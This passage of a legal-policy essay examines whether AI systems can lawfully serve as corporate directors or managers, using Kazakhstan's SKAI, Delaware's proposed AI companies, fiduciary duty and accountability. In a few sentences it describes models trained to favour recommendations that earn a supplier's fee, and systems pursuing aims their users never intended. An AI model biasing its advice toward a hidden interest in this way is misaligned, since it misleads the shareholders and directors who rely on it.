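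Kazakhstan's financial regulator also says that the appointment breaches national law, according to Birchall. SKAI kept its seat. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document that the state railway company filed in Hong Kong in June 2026, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". But Article 54 limits board membership to natural persons, even for a trial appointment.

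### What SKAI's board decides, and who could object

The fund's board has more power over critical decisions than many boards. Ospanov lists the following among its statutory powers:

- placing the fund's shares and setting their price
- buying back the fund's securities
- setting the structure, quantity and conditions of share offerings by group companies on organised markets
- transferring 25% or more of the fund's total assets to take part in another legal entity
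- increasing the fund's liabilities by 10% or more of its equity
- buying or selling 10% or more of the shares in another legal entity
- setting the terms of bonds and other borrowing worth 1% or more of equity

If the fund had $5 billion of equity, like the hypothetical company, its board would decide on any $500 million increase in liabilities and any $50 million loan. The fund has only one shareholder, but its decisions also affect people who own shares in its listed subsidiaries, hold its bonds or invest alongside it.

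Few of those people could challenge a decision on the ground that SKAI took part. Article 58 of the company law lets a director challenge a board decision in court if the board adopted it in breach of the required procedure, but only if the director missed the meeting or voted against the decision. A shareholder can sue if a decision breaks the law or the charter and infringes the rights or legitimate interests of the company or that shareholder. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. Someone who owns shares in a subsidiary is not thereby a shareholder of the fund, so Article 58 does not appear to help them.

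Ospanov therefore advises investors who deal with the fund to seek a written promise that they will be compensated if a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part in it. Buyers of the group's securities may also want official confirmation that the board's decisions are lawful.

Whether SKAI counts as a director can also determine whether a vote by post or electronic ballot is valid. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of its 2025 annual report, the board held 16 of that year's 21 meetings by absentee vote. An absentee decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time to form a quorum, the minimum number of directors who must take part. Suppose the quorum is more than half the board, and SKAI and three of the six human directors return their ballots. If SKAI is a director, four of seven directors have voted, which is enough. If it is not, only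 three of six have voted, and the decision is invalid even if all three agreed.

Someone also has to submit SKAI's ballot. If an employee signs it, someone the shareholder never elected may have cast a director's vote. Article 54 forbids directors to delegate their functions, so even a lawful director could not have let an employee vote in their place.

### Systems without a vote

International Holding Company, a large listed group in Abu Dhabi, avoided these problems in 2024 by making its system, Aiden Insight, a board observer. Axios' *AI shakes up corporate boards* identifies Aiden Insight as the persona of BoardNavigator, a tool the Abu Dhabi company G42 built with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Aiden Insight follows the discussion and offers analysis but has no vote, so the vote count would not change even if a court decided that it should never have attended.

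Lloyds Banking Group gives its system a smaller role. In April 2026 it became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Birchall reports that executives and directors use it to plan agendas, analyse material before important meetings and counter their own biases. Bana and Julka describe the project as a pilot.

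An automated system with observer status cannot vote, but it can still influence the board's decisions. If a director always follows its advice, the system has more power than SKAI would have with a vote on a board whose human members outvote it.

Companies can also give software what they call a vote without making it a director. Bana and Julka describe how Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, appointed a system called Vital in 2014 to analyse biotechnology investments, and they say it earned voting rights on investment decisions. The people in a firm can agree to count a program's opinion this way, but their agreement does not make that opinion a director's vote under company law.

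### Li's proposal for a minority of AI directors

Zhaoyi Li's article *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) proposes changing the law so that AI systems can serve as independent directors. According to Heminway's *Bots as Corporate Directors* (2026), companies would train the systems on past board decisions, and the systems would always be a minority on the board. Li wants them to be treated as something between a human fiduciary and a tool. She expects them to help with familiar weaknesses of human boards, such as directors who are independent on paper but not in practice.

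Li accepts that legislators would have to drop the natural-person rule. She would replace it with a minimum number of human directors, and add term limits and voting rules for the artificial ones. Shareholders could take legal action against an artificial director. Her proposal builds on an argument by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson that companies should be able to hire a firm to act as their board. Extending their idea to software is a larger step than it looks, because a firm, unlike software, can own assets and employ people.

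Li anticipates several criticisms, including bias in the training data, reasoning that directors cannot inspect, and an appearance of objectivity that leads human directors to defer too readily. She also considers the loss of moral judgement and long-term vision, and the danger that courts would apply the business judgment rule to whatever the system produced. She answers with technical safeguards and board procedures. Heminway praises the work but would not recommend an AI colleague to the boards she advises. She also asks how different Li's artificial director is from the public AI tools that directors already consult.

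An AI director's vote counts even if the human directors disagree with it, whereas they can ignore the output of an AI tool. Li's minority rule limits AI directors' power, but a single AI director can still decide any question on which the human directors are evenly divided.

### Delaware's test of AI managers

In July 2025 Delaware's governor signed the Delaware General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution 7* (2025), which directed the state's AI commission to work with the Secretary of State on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents, meaning a supervised trial with some rules suspended. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) described the trial's subject as agentic AI and its use in corporate governance.

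The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create a new kind of entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). It would not change who can sit on a corporation's board. An AIC's owner, called the member, would designate an AI agent as manager, and the agent would run the business without routine human supervision. For this purpose, the draft extends Delaware's definition of a "person" to an AI agent. The agent would have to record every action it takes.

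An AIC can have only one member, who must provide enough capital and owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. The member may alter the agent and can dissolve the company at any time. An AIC that loses its member must dissolve, and no agreement can change that. An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC. These provisions prevent an AIC from becoming Bayern's ownerless company, but an ordinary Delaware LLC may be a member, so one of his LLCs could in theory own an AIC.

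Applicants would list the state laws, regulations and licensing requirements they want waived. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State could grant some or all of the requested exemptions, but no others. A state agency could block an exemption from any rule it enforces. Criminal law, consumer-protection law and liability for civil damages would still apply in full. Two people involved in the plan could not tell Spotlight Delaware which rules applicants might want waived.

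On its face, the draft would let a Delaware corporation request an exemption from section 141(b), since that section is part of the state's code and the draft does not exclude it. The committee would have to interpret the scheme's purpose loosely to grant one, because each test must take place through an AIC. A listed company could more easily delegate an acquisition to software by becoming the member of an AIC, funding it and letting the agent choose the target.

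Suppose the hypothetical company puts $500 million into an AIC, whose agent borrows another $1 billion and pays $1.5 billion for a business worth $900 million. The AIC now owes $100 million more than it owns. With an ordinary subsidiary, limited liability would normally cap the parent's loss at its $500 million, or $5 a share. The draft requires the member to keep the AIC adequately capitalised and lets creditors enforce that duty, so the parent would have to add at least $100 million:

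($500 million + $100 million) ÷ 100 million shares = $6 a share

The AIC has only one member, but a mistake by its agent would affect every shareholder of the parent, and those shareholders would have no vote on the purchase. The parent's directors would have decided to fund the AIC without evaluating the target, and the draft does not address whether that is a lawful use of their powers.

Critics have focused on the liability shield for members. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that law professor Andrew Baker considers it too generous. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, requested documents from the governor in October and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation. Baker's criticism applies less to members that can afford to keep adding money to the AIC.

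The plan also has oversight problems. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plan was presented to the public by Nay, who founded the firm building the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez, the official who would run it. The state would earn fees from each new AIC. The committee would include the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court or a designee, and no court could review its admission decisions. Yet disputes over an AIC's transactions would go to the Court of Chancery, whose rulings the Supreme Court reviews on appeal. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) explains that many of the trial's records would also be exempt from public-records requests.

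No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, when Quinn published her article. Spotlight Delaware expects the legislature to take it up in 2027. If it passes, the programme would run for 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months.

### Three votes to three

Suppose the hypothetical company, incorporated in Delaware, has six human directors and gives a seventh seat to an AI system. The board votes on the $1.5 billion cash acquisition. Three human directors vote for it, three vote against it, and the AI system votes for it.

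The acquisition fails because it needs four votes and has three. Under section 141(b), the board acts by a majority of the directors present. Six directors are present, and the system is not one of them.

| The six human directors | The AI's vote | If the AI's vote counts | If it does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 2 against | Against | Passes 4–3 | Passes 4–2 |
| 3 for, 3 against | For | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–3 |
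| 3 for, 3 against | Against | Fails 3–4 | Fails 3–3 |
| 2 for, 4 against | For | Fails 3–4 | Fails 2–4 |

When all six human directors vote, the AI's invalid vote can change the result only if they split three to three and it votes yes. A company could therefore have an unlawful AI director for years without consequence, and discover the problem only when the board is evenly split on a major acquisition.

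If the officers had already signed the contract, the seller could argue that it reasonably believed they had authority. Section 204 of the Delaware Code allows a board to ratify a defective act, but ratification requires a valid vote of the real directors, who are still divided three to three.

This situation could arise with SKAI, since the June 2026 filing lists six people and SKAI on the fund's board. If SKAI's vote carried a proposal, any of the three directors who voted against it could challenge it under Article 58. If the fund's charter gives the Prime Minister, as chair, a casting vote in a tie, adding SKAI would also have removed that power whenever all seven members vote, because they cannot split evenly.

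A board can use AI to help resolve a tie without giving it a seat. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. If one of the three opponents reads the system's analysis, is persuaded by it and changes her vote, the acquisition passes four to two, and she has relied on advice in the ordinary way. If all six agreed to follow the system whenever they were tied, their agreement would be open to the same objection as the agreement in *Abercrombie*.

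Delaware also allows a charter to give one director more votes than the others. A chair with extra votes could then break a tie after consulting the system. If she always followed its recommendation, the outcome would be the same as if the system had voted, but the vote would legally be hers. The natural-person rule ensures that whoever casts the deciding vote could have refused, owes loyalty to the company and may have to answer for the result, but it cannot make her use her own judgment.

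The board could also reasonably leave the tie unbroken. Half the directors have reviewed and opposed a purchase that would reduce the value of each share by $3 if the target is worth only $1.2 billion, so not buying is a sensible default. A tie is more dangerous when doing nothing could ruin the company, for example if the directors cannot agree on emergency funding. Delaware's section 226 already lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian to break a deadlock that threatens the business with irreparable injury if the shareholders cannot end it.

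## The fiduciary argument: loyalty and judgement owed by people

The natural-person rule puts a human being behind every valid vote on a board, but it does not explain why shareholders should want one there. Fiduciary duty offers a reason. Scholars word the argument differently, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Shareholders entrust power over their investment to directors they have chosen.
2. In return, directors owe loyalty, good faith and independent judgement.
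3. Loyalty and judgement require motives or understanding, which automated systems lack.
4. A director who lets a system decide has therefore not performed the duty.
5. The failure matters most when a decision binds every shareholder and nobody can reverse it.

### Chosen by shareholders

Shareholders of a large company choose its directors only in a loose sense. The board usually proposes the candidates, few investors study them, and at Meta one man's votes decide the result. In Delaware, directors' powers come from statute, not from shareholders. But directors, unlike a bank or a valuation model, have a claim to make the company's decisions because shareholders can replace them.

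Shareholders can elect a decision-maker that isn't human, though. Kazakhstan's government, the sole shareholder of Samruk-Kazyna, elected the AI system SKAI to the company's board. If election were all that mattered, SKAI would have a better claim to decide than most executives, whom shareholders don't elect. The case for human decision-makers therefore has to rest on the duties directors owe once they are in office.

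Britain's Companies Act 2006 lists directors' duties, including good faith in promoting the company's success (section 172), independent judgement (section 173) and reasonable care and skill (section 174). Berkley's *Duties of Fidelity*, a barrister's summary, explains independent judgement as taking personal responsibility. Delaware groups the duties under loyalty and care, with similar results.

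### Does loyalty need a motive?

Suppose two directors vote to pay $1.5 billion for a target worth exactly that. One thinks the purchase will help the company. The other secretly wants to help her brother, who owns the target. Lionel Smith (2024) argues in *The Cough Drops on Loyalty* that the law must distinguish them by their reasons. A fiduciary's use of power is safe from challenge only if she used it for the purpose for which she received it, so a court must examine her state of mind, not the quality of her decision. If software has no state of mind, a court cannot apply this test to it.

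He was replying to Stephen Smith (2016), who argues in *The Deed Not the Motive* that the law should require only that fiduciaries carry out the task they accepted. On this view, the rule against conflicts of interest is a precaution, because a director whose brother is the seller will often do the job badly, and a system that did the job well would lack nothing that matters. Li's case for AI directors draws on a similar idea. Her summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) cites Eugene Volokh's argument that society needs compassionate judgment, even if the judges themselves are not compassionate.

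Galoob and Leib (2018) argue in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* that loyalty depends partly on how a person deliberates and how that deliberation connects with her actions. One objection is that directors are paid, so their motives are never pure. In a later article, *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty*, Galoob and Leib reply that this misunderstands how motive matters to loyalty. Their account makes the case against software less obvious, because current AI models do work through reasons before they answer, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

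A recent British case partly supports each side. In 2016 Spring Media Investments and its investors agreed to work towards selling the company by the end of 2019, and the company put its chair, Francesco Costa, in sole charge of the sale. He believed a later sale would bring more money, so he delayed it and misled the other directors about what he was doing. Then the pandemic destroyed the prospect of a profitable sale.

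In *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Costa (Appellant)* (2026), the UK Supreme Court rejected Costa's defence that he had honestly believed in his plan, holding that good faith governs a director's conduct as well as his thinking. An automated system that ran the sale as agreed and reported truthfully would have met the standard of conduct that Costa failed to meet. But the court also confirmed that judges respect the business view a director "actually and genuinely" holds. O'Leary (2026) explains in *"They'll Thank Me Later" Is Not A Defence* that a director who loyally pursues a poor commercial decision may not breach his fiduciary duty at all. This leniency depends on the decision-maker having a sincere belief.

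The law could work around an automated system's lack of belief. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who use it to objective standards. They note that the law is sometimes more lenient with people to protect their liberty or to avoid deterring useful activity, and that neither reason applies to a program. Their examples are defamation and copyright. If courts extended this reasoning to boards, they would give no credit for good intentions when a system made a bad acquisition, although the directors who deployed it could still fear lawsuits.

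Whether software can be loyal therefore depends on what loyalty means, which is still disputed. The fiduciary argument is weak if it rests only on the claim that software cannot be loyal.

### A decision-maker with no salary or career

Software may seem more loyal than a human executive. A chief executive may gain from an acquisition that costs shareholders money, since larger companies tend to pay their executives more. Board Agenda reported in 2023 that some observers favour robot directors partly because the robots have no conflicts of interest.

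But the people who build, sell and configure the software do have interests. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, imagine a board that buys an acquisition-recommending system from a firm in which one director secretly holds a stake. The training data subtly favours targets that suit the director's stake. The result resembles self-dealing, although the director never touches the output. They compare this with *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver*, in which Britain's House of Lords held directors liable for profiting from their position even though they had acted in good faith and the company had benefited.

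A conflict of interest can arise without any director's involvement. Suppose the system's supplier earns 1% of the price of every completed purchase. It would receive $15 million if the $1.5 billion acquisition went ahead and nothing if the board rejected it. Investment banks often work on similar terms, and experienced directors discount their recommendations accordingly. Directors may not think to discount a model's recommendations, especially if the supplier improved the model by rewarding it for recommendations that led to completed deals.

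Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* describes the same danger for consumers, whose AI agents may end up serving the platforms that run them. It proposes imposing the duty of loyalty on developers and deployers. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, also places the duty on whoever deploys the system. Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, describes how to design systems that comply with fiduciary duties. None of these three accounts of loyalty assumes that software has its own motives, though a system can also pursue aims that neither its supplier nor its user intended.

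Montagnani and Passador suggest that directors disclose any material influence they have over the AI systems the company uses for its decisions, and any benefit they get from them. This modestly extends existing practice and would reveal the director's secret stake, but someone would still have to read the contract to find the supplier's 1%.

### Formulas, managers and models

A better reason why a director cannot simply let a system decide is that the decision must be the director's own, whatever the system's motives. Lionel Smith stresses that only the person who holds a fiduciary power has the authority to decide whether and how to use it. If shareholders elect a woman as director and she lets her cleverer sister decide, she has not made the decision herself, however wise and honest her sister is. The same is true if she lets an AI model decide.

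This makes the argument sturdier, but it is no longer an argument about machines, since it applies equally to a brilliant consultant.

The fiduciary argument also faces the objection that directors routinely delegate decisions. They can let a formula run a share buyback, or let a finance chief set the price of new shares within limits. But the formula is predictable and the finance chief owes duties to the company, while an AI model that picks acquisitions is neither predictable nor bound by such duties.

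Ayres and Balkin would deal with the gap differently. They argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care, and that a company using AI for fiduciary work owes the highest care in training and supervising it. A board could then let a system choose an acquisition and still meet its duty if it had selected, tested and supervised the system well enough. This approach is attractive for the purchase of a small competitor, but it fits badly with a merger, because Delaware's statute requires the board's own approval, and supervising a system carefully is not the same as approving the merger.

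### Why courts defer to directors

Montagnani and Passador argue that the business judgment rule rests on an unstated premise that the directors, even when wrong, mainly made the decision themselves. They had the information, could judge it in context and held the office that carried the discretion. If a system they do not understand in effect made the decision, a court that still defers is no longer respecting anyone's judgement. Montagnani and Passador conclude that deference remains defensible only where such systems "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment".

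They do not ask legislators or courts to reform the rule. They start from the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight and record-keeping for certain high-risk systems. They acknowledge that the Act does not regulate boards, but they expect its standards to influence what courts look for. To earn deference, directors might show records of their deliberations, procedures for handling strange outputs and evidence of disagreement with the system.

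Montagnani and Passador worry that such records could become what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which paperwork replaces judgement. Their own remedies carry the same risk because they also consist largely of records.

Their account of why courts defer is also incomplete. The worry that lawsuits would make directors too cautious still applies when directors use AI. A board that faced liability whenever its system was wrong might refuse to use a system that was right more often than its own members. Judges are no better at valuing acquisition targets when software did the first valuation.

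Reliance on algorithms may differ from other reliance only in degree, although Montagnani and Passador call it different in kind. They support their position with cases such as *Del Monte*, where a Delaware court faulted directors for not questioning conflicted bankers. They therefore seem to assume that the law on relying on bankers also applies to algorithms.

If courts accepted their claim, directors who had merely adopted a system's answer would lose a defence. They might still win by proving that the system was carefully chosen and the price was sensible, and many Delaware charters would protect them from damages for carelessness. So the claim gives directors a reason to think for themselves but does not forbid them to let a system decide.

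### When a decision can be computed

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, starts by explaining that owners give managers discretion because they cannot write a rule for every contingency. A manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price could not benefit if the market price fell. An order to buy at the lowest price helps, but the cheapest supplier may sell poor materials or be in trouble with regulators.

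Fagan argues that this discretion is worth less as more of the relevant factors become computable. The owners could work out the best decision themselves or have a machine do so continuously, under instructions in the company's charter, its bylaws or a contract. The duties of loyalty and care would then matter less, because they exist to govern discretion. A manager would resemble a trustee who looks after property. Fagan gives the example of a newsletter that software compiles, sends out and charges for without human oversight.

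Fagan's argument partly agrees with Montagnani and Passador's. All three tie fiduciary law to discretion, and where no discretion remains, a court has nothing to defer to. They differ over how far software will replace discretion. Fagan claims it will do so only in certain domains, and accepts that machines cannot compute everything a company must decide while some changes remain unforeseeable.

The $1.5 billion acquisition is very different from the newsletter. Its value depends on whether key engineers stay, what rivals do and what regulators allow, and the company may never have bought anything similar. A capable AI model could still produce a decision, but not by applying rules the owners had worked out beforehand. If a rival bidder appeared, for example, the model would have to choose the response itself. It would then have the discretion that the managers used to have, so the reason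 for fiduciary duties would remain.

### Prediction and judgement

Langenbucher describes AI in the boardroom as a "prediction machine", a term she takes from the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. Her example is a bank deciding whether to close branches. A model trained on earlier closures can predict which customers will move to online banking. The board then has to weigh the savings against other considerations and make value judgements. Likewise, in the acquisition, the model estimates the target's cash flows and someone decides what to do about them.

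Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance that the target will prove to be worth $2 billion and a 20% chance that it will be worth only $200 million. The company would pay $1.5 billion in cash. For each of its 100 million shares, the average result is:

(80% × $5) − (20% × $13) = $1.40

Shareholders gain on average, but they also face a one-in-five chance of losing $13 on a $50 share. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies would probably accept that risk, but an employee with most of her savings in the company might not. Under *McRitchie*, directors should not favour shareholders' investments in other companies, but the case does not establish how much risk this company should take.

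Shareholders also differ in how long they hold their shares. Suppose the model forecasts these share values for a different acquisition, leaving interest aside:

| | Without the purchase | With the purchase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who sell after one year | $52 | $48 | −$4 |
| Shareholders who sell after five years | $64 | $70 | +$6 |

If *w* is the weight that the decision-maker gives to those who sell early, the weighted gain per share is:

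6(1 − *w*) − 4*w* = 6 − 10*w*

The purchase is worthwhile if *w* is below 60%. A better forecast would change the 6 and the 4, but no forecast can determine *w*. If the market believed the five-year forecast, the share price would rise at once and the conflict would disappear. But investors often have doubts after a large acquisition, and then the choice of *w* matters.

Prediction and judgement partly overlap. The target's cash flows depend partly on what the buyer does after the acquisition, such as closing a factory or raising prices, so a model's forecast of them depends on assumptions about decisions the board has not yet made.

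AI can make judgements as well as predictions. A current model asked to weigh the two groups of shareholders will give a reasoned answer, quite possibly a better one than a tired director would. But two sensible people could choose 40% and 70% without either making an error, so ability does not settle who should choose. Directors have a claim to do so because shareholders elected them and can remove them.

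### Weights that shareholders set in advance

Shareholders could make some of these choices themselves. Zhao, in *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions*, suggests that a company's founders set an AI system's goals and decide how it should balance different interests before they register the company. A benefit corporation, which commits itself to a public purpose as well as profit, could program that purpose into the system.

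A charter might set *w* at 50%, which would allow the purchase in the table, since 6 − 5 = 1. It might also forbid any acquisition with more than a 10% chance of costing shareholders $10 a share. That limit would rule out the riskier deal, despite its average gain of $1.40.

Such rules would express what shareholders want, but decisions would still depend heavily on the system's estimates. If the model estimated the chance of a $10 loss at 9%, the company could buy, but at 11% it could not. The outcome of one acquisition cannot show which estimate was right. Shareholders also change, so a weight that suited the founders in 2026 may not suit the pension funds that own the company in 2036. And the charter would contain no weight for trade-offs nobody had foreseen, such as buying a profitable firm whose main customer later comes under sanctions.

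In the Costa case, investors agreed in advance to seek a sale by the end of 2019. The man in charge expected to do better by waiting, but the agreement turned out to be the better plan, because a company that kept to it would have tried to sell before the pandemic. This is some evidence for fixed instructions, though a deadline can just as easily force a sale in a terrible market.

The Court of Appeal had also held that the agreement conclusively defined success for the company, so Costa was not free to form his own view. The Supreme Court did not need to decide that point and left it open. If later courts adopt the Court of Appeal's view, British shareholders' agreements could settle more of the matters now left to directors' judgement. Every shareholder was a party to the agreement in this case, which would be close to impossible to arrange in a large listed company.

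### When the system is more accurate

High stakes may favour whichever decision-maker is right more often, and that could be the software. Suppose that in decisions like the $1.5 billion cash purchase, directors would approve an overpayment of $300 million 30% of the time and a system would do so 20% of the time. The overpayment costs $3 a share. If the two are otherwise equally good, leaving the decision to the directors costs shareholders an average of:

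(30% − 20%) × $3 = 30 cents a share

That is $30 million for each such decision. Anyone who still wants directors to decide should be able to say what shareholders get for the money.

The comparison is too favourable to the system because directors can also use the system for advice. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that using AI as a manager is desirable only if it creates more value than using it as a tool. If directors with the system's advice made the error 22% of the time, the cost of keeping them in charge would fall to 6 cents. The cost could be higher, since people often reject good advice.

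In practice, nobody would know these error rates. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 30% rate with reasonable confidence would take almost 300 comparable decisions from each side, far more than one company will ever make. This uncertainty does not automatically favour people, because their record with acquisitions is just as hard to measure.

The decision's irreversibility is a reason to let someone with a duty to shareholders stop the transaction before the company signs, but it adds little to the case for relying on people more generally. Shareholders can remove bad directors, as James Hardie's did, but that does not bring back the $300 million. When nobody can correct a mistake later, shareholders need more checking beforehand, and a second system might do some of it better than another director.

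### A duty to use AI

Some scholars think the duty of care may come to require directors to use AI. Helleringer and Möslein expect AI to widen directors' duty to gather enough information before they decide. The Ghent scholar Floris Mertens, quoted in Board Agenda, goes further and suggests that the duty to be well informed "may very well evolve into the duty to rely on the output of AI", though only for decisions that rest on data analysis. Montagnani and Passador think that failing to adopt AI may become a breach once its use for risk analysis and compliance is standard in the industry.

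Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, predicts that boards will find it harder to excuse missing a risk that available tools could have found. The article cites a survey in which 49% of directors were reviewing which board decisions should remain human-led. The World Economic Forum published the article, but Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which produced the survey and sells technology to boards.

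A duty to consult AI is compatible with the fiduciary argument. Directors would have to obtain the system's analysis, as they might obtain a bank's, and then make up their own minds. If the system would have found $300 million of hidden debt in a takeover target's accounts and the directors never asked it to look, shareholders would have good reason to complain. A duty to follow the output would not be compatible, because directors who disagreed with the system would have to obey it to satisfy the duty of care and disregard it to satisfy the duty of independent judgement.

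Zhao's proposal lies between the two. Directors would have to use AI to suggest options and then disclose how they responded. Zhao acknowledges the cost of obtaining the data and the danger that boards will rely on the system too much. The disclosure could make that danger worse. If directors have to justify publicly every recommendation they reject, accepting is safer, particularly because shareholders suing over a failed acquisition would quote the warning the directors ignored. A fairer rule would also make directors explain why they accepted a recommendation.

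Under Zhao's procedure, the system may also discard unsuitable options before the board sees them, so the remaining list will already reflect any weight the system gives to risk or to short-term shareholders. To make that judgement themselves, directors would need to set the criteria and look at some of the rejected options.

### Consent in the charter

If directors owe their judgement to shareholders, perhaps shareholders can release them from that duty. British law allows this to some extent. Under section 173 of the Companies Act 2006, a director does not breach the duty of independent judgement by acting in a way the company's constitution authorises. The section does not mention automated systems, but a constitution could arguably authorise directors to follow one. They would still owe good faith and reasonable care, so they could not follow a recommendation they knew to be absurd.

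South African law seems to allow less. According to Bizcommunity, a company's constitution or a shareholders' agreement may require the board to consult an AI system before a final decision, but directors must still inform themselves and apply their own minds. In Delaware, members of an LLC can waive fiduciary duties altogether in their agreement, but shareholders of a corporation have no general power to do so.

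Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, considers what safeguards owners would need if an AI became a manager in its own right. Owners could write fiduciary duties into a contract with it, reserve approval of specific matters, monitor it and keep the power to remove it. Rhee thinks the AI would first have to be capable of legal personhood, which no current system is. Owners could adopt the other safeguards now, and reserving approval of specific matters would return the decision on a particular acquisition to people.

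A charter clause is stronger evidence of shareholders' consent if it was in place before they invested. If the clause is there when the company first sells shares to the public, investors who dislike it can pay less or stay away, although index funds may have to buy eventually. A later amendment is harder to defend. Suppose holders of 60 million of the hypothetical company's 100 million shares vote to let a system choose acquisitions, and the system then overpays by $300 million in cash. The holders of the other 40 million shares lose $120 million under an arrangement they rejected. Majorities also bind minorities in merger votes, but those shareholders know which merger they are voting on.

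Consent also goes out of date as the software changes. Shareholders might approve a system based on its test results, and the supplier might replace the underlying model within months. The charter could require a new vote after each major change, but this would soon become impractical for a company that updates often. If the clause instead covers any system the board may select, shareholders depend on the directors' loyalty and judgement in choosing the software.

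## The accountability argument: someone must answer for the decision

The accountability argument concerns what happens after a decision, whereas the fiduciary argument concerns how directors reach it. If an acquisition costs shareholders $300 million, they will want someone to answer for it, which can mean giving reasons, losing the power to decide again, paying for the damage or being punished.

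An automated system can meet some of the demands of accountability. It can give reasons at greater length than most directors, though these may not be the reasons that produced its answer. A company can also remove a system, often more easily than a chief executive whose contract promises a large severance payment. But shareholders cannot vote the software out themselves, so they have to persuade the directors to remove it or replace the directors.

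Compensation doesn't have to come from a person. Software owns nothing, but the company, the supplier or an insurer can pay for its mistakes. Punishment is more difficult, because a court can fine a company but not imprison it, and the shareholders bear the fine. Switching off a system protects shareholders from its next mistake, but the prospect of being switched off doesn't reliably make the system more careful beforehand.

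### From answering to deciding

Put as a series of steps, the case for a human decider rests on deterrence and redress:

1. Shareholders need decision-makers to have a reason to avoid careless and disloyal decisions, and they need redress when that fails.
2. Only someone with something to lose, such as money, a career or liberty, has such a reason.
3. Software has none of these to lose.
4. A penalty is fair and useful only if it falls on someone who could have changed the outcome.
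5. A person must therefore make the decisions that matter most to shareholders.

The need for someone to answer for a decision does not show that a person must make it. A dog's owner may have to pay when it bites someone, although the owner never decided that it should, and that risk gives the owner a good reason to keep the dog on a lead. The law could likewise hold directors responsible for choosing, testing and supervising an acquisition system without requiring them to judge each acquisition.

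That would work reasonably well for a system that makes many similar decisions, because directors could see its mistakes and correct it. It would work badly for a $1.5 billion acquisition that the company makes once and cannot undo. This supports giving a person a veto over the purchase, but it does not show that a person has to find the target or work out the price.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. In that case, Matthias thought, nobody has enough control to deserve the blame, so society must either give up such machines or accept that some of the harm they cause is nobody's fault.

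The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a case in which a senior manager at a financial firm approves an AI tool that has tested well, despite advice that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly for reasons nobody can yet fix. The average decision time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same outcome as before, only faster, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under Britain's current rules.

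But the manager knew that some customers might suffer. Accepting a known risk is a decision, and a regulator could ask whether the benefits justified the risk and whether the firm had planned to find and compensate the people it harmed. Matthias's gap is wider when nobody could have foreseen that kind of failure.

Company law deliberately protects careful directors from liability for honest mistakes, so it already accepts that nobody will be liable for some bad decisions. Anyone who objects to automated decisions because nobody would be liable for a system's mistakes has to explain why that is acceptable when directors make the mistakes.

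Naming a responsible person does not close the accountability gap if that person lacks control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. Much of the blame went to the pilots, who had to take over suddenly in conditions for which automation had given them little practice.

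Suppose the hypothetical company requires a vice-president to approve each of its system's thirty $50 million purchases. She has ten minutes for each one and cannot see the seller's accounts. Her signature satisfies a rule that a human must approve every purchase, but she has no real chance to prevent losses. If the purchases fail, she is still the obvious person to dismiss. Holding her responsible would be fair only if she had the accounts, time to read them and a boss who accepts refusals. Directors are less likely to be in her position because they can set the terms on which the system operates.

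### People who have to sign

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and must report serious weaknesses to the auditors and the board's audit committee. Under section 906, an officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements faces up to 20 years in prison.

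Section 302 does not mention automated systems or require the officers to prepare the accounts themselves. Even if software produced every figure, the two officers would still answer for the report and the controls behind it. This arrangement works for accounts because auditors can compare them with the company's records and the company can correct them later. It works less well for acquisitions, because the officers would eventually have to certify accounts that wrote down the overpriced target, but would never have to certify that buying it was sensible.

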